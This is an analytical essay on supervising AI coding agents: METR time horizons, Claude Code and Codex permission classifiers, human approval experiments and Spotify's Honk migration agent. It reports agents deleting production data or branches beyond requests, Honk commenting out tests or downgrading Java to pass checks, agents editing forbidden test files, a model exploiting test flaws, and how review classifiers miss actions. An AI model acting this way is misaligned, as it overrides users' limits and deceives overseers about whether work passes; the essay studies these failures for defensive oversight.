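METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures how success changes with the length of a task. It records or estimates how long skilled people need for each of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs agents on the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

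```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

t = time the task takes a person
h = the agent's 50% time horizon
b = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer
```

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is h × (1/4)^(1/b). Both are measured by how long the task takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster.

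METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides evidence on the choice between the two models. GPT-5, now an old model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This split is close to the mixture that fits the upgrades.

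The horizons below come from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces with 95% confidence intervals. The ratio is the first horizon divided by the second.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Interval for 50% horizon | Interval for 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 | 2.7–10.4 h | 21–105 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 5.4 | 3.3–13.6 h | 32–132 min |
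| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 | 5.3–60.6 h | 27–170 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 4.3 | 3.9–11.6 h | 52–159 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 6.3 | 3.1–12.8 h | 24–109 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 | 8.5–55.1 h | 1.6–6.7 h |

If agents made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, the 50% horizon would be only about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The actual ratios are larger, so success falls more gradually with length than compounding alone would produce. We would expect this if some short tasks contain a blocking step and some long ones don't. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something similar in data on 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, although difficulty rose with length outside that range.

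The ratios are weak evidence, however, because the curve has only two parameters, so a few surprising results can shift all of it. In March, as a test, METR (2026) counted every Claude Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. That would cut the ratio from ten to about four. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

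Outside critics' estimates of the 80% horizon differ by even more. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty that the best agents' true 80% horizon was only about 6 minutes, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation because it is fitted to all the tasks at each length, and the critic admitted misdescribing METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's.

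In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns against using horizons to decide what to delegate. An agent can't necessarily be trusted with tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its set of tasks.

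Cheating is a further problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but METR endorsed neither number.

METR published new measurements in November that include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

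Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. He calculates that the METR-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These are one commentator's calculations, and they compare different kinds of work. Some real requests are also impossible to fulfill as written. If a fifth of requests were impossible, an agent would have no 80% horizon, however good it was at the others.

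### A thousand repositories

A migration across a company's repositories is usually many short jobs rather than one long one. METR similarly counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent's safety for this work depends on how often it fails on short jobs and whether anybody notices, so a longer time horizon does not necessarily make it safer.

Suppose an agent upgrades a package in 1,000 repositories, and every change passes its checks but has a 2% chance of being wrong. The team will merge about 20 wrong changes without knowing which they are. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.98^1,000, or about one in 600 million. Even at a 98% success rate per upgrade, a large company is practically certain to have some silent failures.

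The errors may well be correlated, because the same agent edits every repository to use the same new package. If the package were glob, for example, the agent might correctly rename the function everywhere but overlook that glob no longer sorts its results. Every program that relied on the order would then be wrong for the same reason.

When failures share a cause, the average number of failures can stay the same while the worst case gets far worse. If there is a one-in-ten chance that all 200 repositories fail together, a migration averages 20 failures, the same as if each repository had a separate one-in-ten chance of failing. Nine migrations out of ten would go perfectly, so the team would learn to trust the agent, and the tenth could break 200 services at once.

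Running the agent again helps little when the runs fail for the same reason. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes confident, consistent and silent failures by coding agents, and notes that voting among repeated runs assumes the runs are independent. If the agent assumes in every run that glob sorts its results, three runs will agree on the same mistake. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests improvements to qualities such as speed, one configuration scored zero in all five runs.

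A shared cause does make the repair easier. Once someone finds one program that depended on the sorted order, they can find most of the others by searching for similar calls, whereas they would have to find 20 unrelated mistakes one at a time.

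## Can people supervise an agent by approving its commands?

People are poor at judging an agent's commands one by one, at least when a dangerous command is rare among dozens of harmless ones. In an experiment by Anthropic, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, while a second AI model approved 11% of the same commands.

A reviewer may still catch a wrong edit in a pull request, but a command that deletes a database takes effect immediately. Apart from a sandbox and limited credentials, approval is the last chance to stop such a command.

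### From planning only to no prompts

Claude Code has six permission modes, which determine what the agent can do without asking. Anthropic describes them in its documentation.

| Mode | What goes ahead without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading files and exploring the project | The agent can't edit source code until the user approves its plan |
| Manual | Reading files in the project and running read-only commands | The user approves or refuses each action |
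| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and simple file commands in the working folder | The user approves or refuses each action |
| Auto | Reading, edits in the working folder and whatever a second model approves | The second model blocks the action and the agent looks for another way |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and those the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses automatically |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few drastic actions, such as deleting the home folder, still bring up a prompt |

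Developers can add their own rules to any mode. A "deny" rule blocks matching commands, an "ask" rule prompts the user for approval, and an "allow" rule normally skips the prompt. The "don't ask" mode suits automated jobs such as CI, where nobody is available to answer.

An agent upgrading glob in Manual mode might ask for approval half a dozen times, to install the package, edit two files and run the tests. A careful developer could read all those requests, but a migration across hundreds of files could produce hundreds.

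### How people answer the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule to pre-approve some shell commands. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node.js program, which lets the agent do almost anything.

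The 97% figure doesn't prove that people approve without looking, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

Surveys give better evidence of inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. The true figures are probably worse, since people tend to overstate their diligence. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

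Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

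Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably didn't make people careless. Some other difference between the groups, such as working somewhere that takes more risks, more likely explains both why some developers had heard of incidents and why they reviewed less closely. But the result gives little support to the idea that warning developers will fix the problem.

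### Letting a second model decide

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. If the action matches one of the user's rules, the rule usually settles it. Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
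2. Reading files and editing them in the working folder normally go ahead.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, which is mainly shell commands and network requests.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer.

If automatic review blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Automatic review resumes when the user approves the next action.

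By default, the classifier blocks actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that go beyond the request. These include permanently destroying files that existed before the session, changing a production database's structure, merging a pull request that no human has approved and turning off CI checks. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this as going beyond the request, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

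The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. It doesn't receive command output either, so it can't distinguish a job name the agent found in a list from one the agent made up.

To save time, the classifier first decides quickly whether to block an action, and reasons about the action only if that decision is to block it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. However, reasoning also led the classifier to clear some actions it should have blocked. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about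 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorized by the user. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize it to overwrite the project's history on the server. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode also missed some actions of this kind.

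These figures come from the version Anthropic introduced in March 2026. The company has since moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more information. For example, when the classifier checks a command that could discard unsaved work, its input now includes whether there is any.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic published its main evidence for automatic review in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most subscribers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

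The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to work out the full results:

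| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and auto mode's classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A person who clicks through every prompt would therefore have added almost no protection.

The experiment is good evidence that people under these conditions miss obvious dangers, but it probably exaggerates how badly developers do at work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so some may have noticed the danger and not cared. The decline over a session may be due partly to fatigue and partly to which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click fast see more of them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that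 came out ahead.

"Clearly dangerous" commands are also the easiest to recognize for a classifier that judges text. The agent that emptied a production database did so with `prisma migrate diff`, which looks like a harmless comparison. So the 89% figure may be too high for the commands that cause real accidents.

In a smaller experiment, people did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that handled tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven, and that an automatic reviewer blocked about 54%. (The reviewer was a different system from auto mode, so its 54% can't be compared with the 89%.)

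Yan's participants judged only 18 actions, more than a third of them bad, in familiar subjects. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a long series of technical ones. The difference suggests that people can judge an agent's actions when they see only a few and understand the consequences. Supervising a long maintenance job is much more like the task Anthropic's testers had.

### Harm in real sessions

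Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

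This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned the sessions at random. Developers who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on production systems, where mistakes do more harm.

The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 50 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 150 of every 1,000 auto sessions, perhaps because auto sessions run longer. There would be about three serious cases per 1,000 manual sessions and nearly four per 1,000 auto sessions, making auto mode slightly worse overall. The true flagging rates may be very different, but without knowing them we can't tell from the comparison which mode is safer.

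### What the text of a command leaves out

A command's text doesn't always show a person or a classifier what the command will do. `make clean` normally deletes files that a build produced, but the project defines what the command does, and a badly written definition could delete the source code. The approval prompt would look the same in both cases. `npm test` has the same problem, since it runs whatever the project's manifest and test files contain.

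*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that shows its reviewer each command's effects as well as the command itself. Caper saves the state of a sandbox, runs the command there, and records which files changed and which network connections the command attempted. The reviewer, which is a model, then compares these effects with the user's request. The changes stay if the model allows the command; otherwise Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

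In tests, replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm. The share fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 tasks with various dangers, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool quietly deleted or overwrote a file. Both the agent and the classifier used models from other companies, so the rates for auto mode as Anthropic ships it could be quite different.

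A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues made a harmless version of each of the 102 tasks, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When they gave Caper's reviewing model only the conversation and the command, it prevented much of the harm but also blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless versions. When they also gave it the command's effects, it blocked only 1.0% of them.

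Running a command before approval works only if its effects stay inside the sandbox. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't undo a request that has reached another company's server, so it ran the tests with network access turned off. An agent that installs packages would need an exception for the package registry.

### Fixed limits or a classifier?

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, and he still prefers a sandbox's fixed limits, as he has since auto mode first appeared. He wants to run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

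A miss rate of 11% matters more as an agent does more work. If an agent attempted ten dangerous commands over a year, and the classifier had an independent 89% chance of blocking each one, it would have only a 31% chance of blocking all ten. By contrast, a sandbox that hides the production password from the agent will hide it on every attempt.

Anthropic replies that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep. Developers have to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, agrees that sandboxes are annoying "even when done right".

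Approval prompts can make an agent less safe if people get so annoyed that they remove the protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with Codex. Some users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed, which suggests the same habit.

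I find this a good argument for having a classifier, but a poor one for doing without a sandbox. A fixed limit is better for blocking access to anything the agent never needs, such as the password to a customer database, but it can't help with an action that is right in one situation and wrong in another. For example, an agent may need to delete files in the project folder, and only the user's request shows which ones. A classifier can at least consider that request. Claude Code lets developers use a classifier and a sandbox together.

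#### How Codex combines them

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands without asking. It requests approval to go beyond those limits, for example to reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second agent answers these requests instead of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company:

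| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Reviewing agent approved | 713 |
| Reviewing agent refused | 7 |
| Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Codex interrupted people after three of seven refusals and found a safer way to continue after the other four. With manual approval, it would have interrupted them 720 times.

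OpenAI's reviewing agent gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It sees the output of relevant commands and the coding agent's visible messages, and it can look things up in the project without changing anything. This should help it check facts, such as whether a folder is temporary, but it also exposes the reviewer to the coding agent's own account of what it is doing. When Anthropic gave its classifier similar information, the classifier got worse at catching agents that went too far. OpenAI reports that its reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in a set of artificial cases where agents went too far. The two companies used different tests, so their results don't show which design is better.

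Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. OpenAI cautions that the system does not guarantee security and examines only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. An agent can therefore delete the wrong folder inside the project without a reviewer seeing the command first.

### Where a person's approval is more useful

Users may reject so many plans partly because a plan is easier to judge than a command. The agent presents it once per task, in ordinary language, before starting work. For the glob upgrade, a good plan would name the new version, the two files to edit and any changes in behavior listed in the release notes. If the plan didn't mention behavior, a reviewer could ask about it and might learn of the change in sorting before the agent edited anything.

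Claude Code's option for rejecting a plan is "keep planning", so many of the rejections counted in the 39% rate are probably requests for a different design. The rate does not measure the share of bad plans that people caught. This fits the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, in which 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command.

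Approving a plan doesn't restrict the agent to the commands in it. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally switches the session to auto mode. The PocketOS agent decided to delete a volume only after it ran into a credential mismatch, so a plan written at the start would probably not have included the deletion.

Developers can also set their own limits. If a developer tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to push changes to the server. But the classifier relies on that instruction being in the conversation, and compaction may remove it, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

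A rule that tells the agent to ask first is weaker because it only postpones the decision. In Yan's experiment, each participant in one group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 actions that nobody had requested, and the participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

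Ask rules make the most sense for a few important commands, so that prompts are rare enough for the developer to read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

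## What catches a wrong change before it reaches users?

Builds and tests can stop a change that is plainly broken. If a change passes them but is still wrong, a reviewer or the release process has to catch it. The reviewer may have many similar changes to read, and the release process can limit how many users the change affects and for how long.

Spotify has described this path in unusual detail for its coding agent, Honk, which runs Claude in containers on the company's servers with no developer watching. Honk took on the migrations that Spotify's earlier scripts couldn't finish. It once took three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests, but by March 2026 it took ten days, according to InfoQ.

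### Three ways for Honk to fail

The third part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* divides Honk's failures into three types. Sometimes Honk produces no pull request, which is a minor annoyance because at worst someone has to make the change by hand. Sometimes it produces one that fails CI, and an engineer has to decide whether to fix the half-finished code. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but is functionally wrong. Such errors are hard to spot in a migration that touches thousands of components, and they can break things in production.

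Spotify blames the two worse outcomes on components with few tests, agents that make changes nobody asked for, and agents that can't work out how to run the build.

If a check stops a broken change before the pull request opens, the engineer gets no pull request, which is better than getting a bad one even if Honk never fixes the change. But the check only works for errors it can detect.

### Checks that run before a pull request opens

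Honk tests its work with programs that Spotify calls verifiers. Each one handles a particular kind of project and switches itself on when it recognizes the files. The Maven verifier, for example, runs if there is a `pom.xml` in the project's top folder. Honk has a single tool for calling them and doesn't know which ones will run:

```
verify(project):
    for each verifier that applies to this project:
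        run its formatter, build or tests
        if it fails:
            return the relevant error messages
    return a short success message
```

Hiding the details saves space in the context window, since Honk doesn't have to learn each build system or read pages of output. Many of the verifiers originally used text patterns to pick out the important errors. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a talk by two Spotify engineers, reports that these hand-written rules became too complicated across so many build systems, and that Spotify switched to using another language model to pick out the errors.

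Honk can call the tool at any time, but it can't skip the final check. When it tries to finish, a stop hook runs every relevant verifier. If one fails, the pull request doesn't open and the user gets an error message. A false report of success from Honk therefore does less harm here, because it has no effect on whether the pull request opens.

The verifiers run the project's tests as Honk left them, so they can miss wrong changes. Early versions of Honk commented out failing tests or downgraded Java, and an ordinary build passes with either change. Detecting such changes requires comparing them with what the user asked for.

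### A model as judge

After the verifiers passed, Spotify had a second model, the judge, check whether the diff (the lines that Honk had added and removed) matched the original prompt. The judge's most common reason for a veto was that Honk had gone beyond its instructions, for example by refactoring working code or disabling flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others.

Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and Honk corrected itself in about half of those. The other half, about one session in eight, did not lead to an acceptable change.

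These figures show how often the judge intervened, but Spotify had not formally evaluated it when it published them, so they don't show how often it was right. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 changes were wrong. Two very different judges could each veto 250:

| | Wrong changes vetoed | Correct changes vetoed | Wrong changes let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good judge | 180 of 200 | 70 of 800 | 20 |
| A useless judge | 50 of 200 | 200 of 800 | 150 |

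A useless judge could veto a quarter of all changes at random. Honk's recovery rate doesn't show whether Spotify's judge does better, because "recovered" only means that the judge accepted a later version. Honk might have fixed a real mistake or reworked a correct change until the judge stopped objecting. To find out, Spotify could have had engineers label a few hundred changes as right or wrong without knowing the judge's verdicts, then compared the labels with those verdicts.

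InfoQ reports that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes. As the models improved, Spotify removed it and relied on verification steps in Honk's prompt. That may well have been right, since an agent that has stopped disabling tests doesn't need a second model to look for disabled tests. But an instruction is weaker protection than a check. In *RepoRescue*, several agents edited test files although their instructions forbade it. A short script could flag every pull request that deletes a test or lowers the Java version, and it would take almost no effort to keep running.

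No judge that reads only the prompt and the diff would catch the sorting change in the glob upgrade. The diff does exactly what the request asks, and the new behavior is in glob's own code, which the diff doesn't show.

### Moving the checks into CI

At first, the verifiers ran beside Honk on Linux machines with one type of processor. But Spotify's iPhone apps need macOS to build, and some of its backend systems use a different type of processor. Other tests failed because Honk's container lacked credentials or couldn't run Docker. According to ZenML, Spotify's first solution was to skip some of those tests, which made verification much less useful.

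Spotify then separated where Honk works from where its changes run. Honk now pushes a branch to GitHub, and a verification service starts the company's ordinary CI builds, waits for them and returns the results. The pull request opens only after the builds pass. CI already has the right machines and permissions, so Honk's container doesn't need them. This moves some of the risk to CI, which now runs agent-written code that can access any credentials available to the builds.

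It also changes what reviewers see. Suppose that out of 100 changes, 70 are correct, 20 fail CI and 10 pass but are wrong. Reviewers now receive 80 changes instead of 100, which saves them a good deal of time, but the 80 still include the 10 wrong ones that passed. Since every pull request they receive has a green tick, the tick no longer helps them decide which ones to distrust.

### A migration with no tests to run

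A later installment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a job in which Honk couldn't check its work at all. Spotify wanted to retire two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data on a schedule) read directly. The company estimated that converting the pipelines by hand would take about ten engineering weeks.

The pipelines used three frameworks: Scio, BigQuery Runner and dbt. The engineers running the migration left out the Scio pipelines because they varied so much between teams that the prompt became unmanageable. The BigQuery Runner and dbt pipelines were more uniform but, unlike the Scio pipelines, rarely had tests that ran during a build. Honk therefore worked only on the pipelines where it had no way to verify the result.

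The first instructions, which Claude had adapted from a guide for human engineers, didn't specify which old field corresponded to which new one, and Honk often picked the wrong match. Results improved once the engineers listed every match in a table. Where the right field depended on the pipeline's purpose, they told Honk to leave the code unchanged and add a comment linking to the guide. The teams that owned the pipelines tested the changes by hand before merging them.

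A change that matches the wrong fields is easy to merge by mistake. If both fields contain dates, the pipeline will run normally but fill a report with the wrong dates. One way to check for this without a test suite is to run the old and new versions on the same day's data and compare the output. An agent could write that comparison.

Spotify rolled out 240 pull requests this way and estimates that it saved ten engineering weeks. Ten weeks was the original estimate for the whole job, but the rollout excluded the Scio pipelines and the owning teams did the testing, so the real saving was probably smaller. The engineers concluded that Spotify needs to require tests across its repositories for agents to do this work.

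### Which upgrades should go to an agent?

Every agent run uses model time, CI time and perhaps a reviewer's attention, which are wasted if the upgrade needs only a new version number. Fan and colleagues tested whether a program that needs little compute could predict which upgrades would need a repair, so that only those would go to an agent. They used the pull requests they had labeled by hand.

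Fan and colleagues' router uses only a pull request's title and a few simple facts, such as whether a bot opened it. It is a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights and ranks the pull requests by their totals. The researchers scored each project with a version trained only on other projects, so the router couldn't succeed by memorizing that project's habits.

| Pull requests sent to the agent | Number sent | Repairs among them | Number sent per repair |
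|---|---|---|---|
| All | 497 | 72 | 6.90 |
| A random fifth | 99 | 14.4 on average | 6.90 |
| The fifth that the router ranked highest | 99 | 37 | 2.68 |
| The highest fifth, using later history too | 99 | 47 | 2.11 |

The version in the last row could also use commits added after the pull request opened, with messages such as "fix tests". Those commits exist because a person had already found the problem, so a team wouldn't have them when deciding where to send a new upgrade. Fan and colleagues include the result to warn that studies based on old pull requests can make prediction look easier than it is.

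The usable router found about half the repairs with a fifth of the agent runs, and missed the other 35. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a run costs. If a run costs a dollar, skipping 398 runs saves $398, or about $11 for every repair missed. That pays for about seven minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so a team with cheap runs should probably send the agent many more than a fifth of its upgrades.

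The results may also be less favorable for ordinary updates, which probably need repairs less often than the ones in this sample, so a larger share of the router's choices would be false alarms. Only one person labeled the pull requests, and the labels show whether people had to make a repair, not whether an agent could have made it.

A simpler rule is to let the bot open its pull request, run CI and send any failures to an agent. Fan and colleagues didn't compare their router with this rule. The rule should work well when a library removes or renames a function, but it would miss changes in behavior that the tests don't cover. A router might be more useful for choosing which passing upgrades to review more closely. Asking a language model instead of using a router may not be much better. In a small pilot, a DeepSeek model was given 60 upgrades and correctly flagged only 5 of the 12 that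 had needed repairs.

### What human review adds

Reviewing a pull request is easier than approving an agent's commands one at a time, because the reviewer sees the whole change and nothing takes effect until it merges. But reviewers have more and more to read. Spotify reports 76% more pull requests since its engineers adopted AI tools, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged each month has more than doubled. Honk produces 1,000 pull requests every ten days. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes 167 hours, or about 21 working days for one person. Spotify's engineers say review is now the bottleneck, and compare reviewers to pilots who monitor an autopilot.

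It is hard to tell how well reviewers catch wrong changes. Acceptance rates are easy to collect but depend heavily on who reviews the changes, as they did at WhatsApp, and a merged change can still be wrong.

The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, discusses two more recent sets of figures, both from companies that sell software to engineering teams. New Relic surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026. At the time of review, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code, but 78% reported more production incidents that they could trace to it. The code may have faults that reviewers miss because it looks good. Companies may also be making more changes. If a company doubles its number of changes and each is a quarter less likely to cause an incident, it still has 50% more incidents.

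Faros AI analyzed activity by 22,000 developers and found that changes merged without any review had risen by 31.3%. As paddo points out, neither company connects a particular review with a later failure, so we can't tell from the figures how many defects reviewers miss, or how many of the unreviewed changes a reviewer would have stopped. Some of those changes may not have needed a reviewer. Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority with no human involved.

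Spotify is trying to reduce the load on reviewers. It closes stale pull requests, gives engineers an inbox that ranks the ones waiting for them, and is considering merging documentation changes automatically. It also wants its projects to be more alike, because agents make fewer mistakes in uniform code and reviewers can read the result faster.

A riskier measure is to let the engineer running a migration approve its pull requests, instead of waiting for the teams that own the code. That engineer knows the new package well and has seen how the agent's earlier attempts went wrong. In a glob migration, the engineer would be the most likely to know that glob no longer sorts its results. But only the team that owns a service is likely to know whether it depends on the order. ZenML says the owning teams can still see the changes, which helps if someone tells them what to look for.

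When there are too many pull requests to read properly, reviewing a random sample carefully is a reasonable alternative to skimming them all. If 2% of 1,000 changes are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong change. Finding one can also help the reviewer find others with the same cause.

### The upgrade that passed its checks

Singer describes an upgrade that passed Spotify's checks and then failed in production, but he doesn't name the package or say what the checks missed. Spotify merges most changes of this kind automatically, so quite possibly nobody read this one before it was merged.

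In response, Spotify is strengthening its safeguards, expanding its capacity to roll changes back, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns each service. The last two measures would shorten the time a bad upgrade does damage, though they wouldn't stop it from going out. They suggest that Spotify was unhappy with how long recovery took or with who was available to help.

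Better tests might have caught the upgrade, but some failures appear only in production. Spotify already tests whether the Java libraries on its central list work together before it adopts a new version of any of them. Those tests can't reproduce the traffic, data and settings of nearly 3,000 production services.

ilert's *Postmortem Library* summarizes a comparable GitHub failure from June 2026. A code review service automatically used the latest release of a dependency, and an incompatible release broke it. Jobs that had already started kept running until they hit their time limits. GitHub decided to pin the dependency to a version known to work and to check later versions for compatibility before adopting them. It also promised shorter time limits and better monitoring for reviews that don't finish.

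### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users or servers and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. Spotify releases its mobile app to employees first, then to alpha testers, beta testers, 1% of users and finally everybody, according to daily.dev's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*. Teams also test their own features by hand before a release. For server software, a company can send a few percent of requests to the new version and compare its errors with those of the old one.

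In April 2025, Spotify engineers changed the software that receives the company's incoming traffic, and they applied the change to every region at once. The servers crashed together, causing an outage of nearly three and a half hours, according to Spotify's *Incident Report*. No agent was involved. If the engineers had started with one region, the crash would have affected only that region's users.

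The first stage of a rollout needs enough traffic to reveal the problem. Suppose an upgrade makes one request in 1,000 fail, and 1% of requests go to the new version. A service with 10 million requests an hour would have about 100 failures in the first hour, which should be easy to notice. A service with 100,000 requests an hour would average only one, with a 37% chance of none. Small services need to send a larger share of requests to the new version or wait longer before expanding the rollout.

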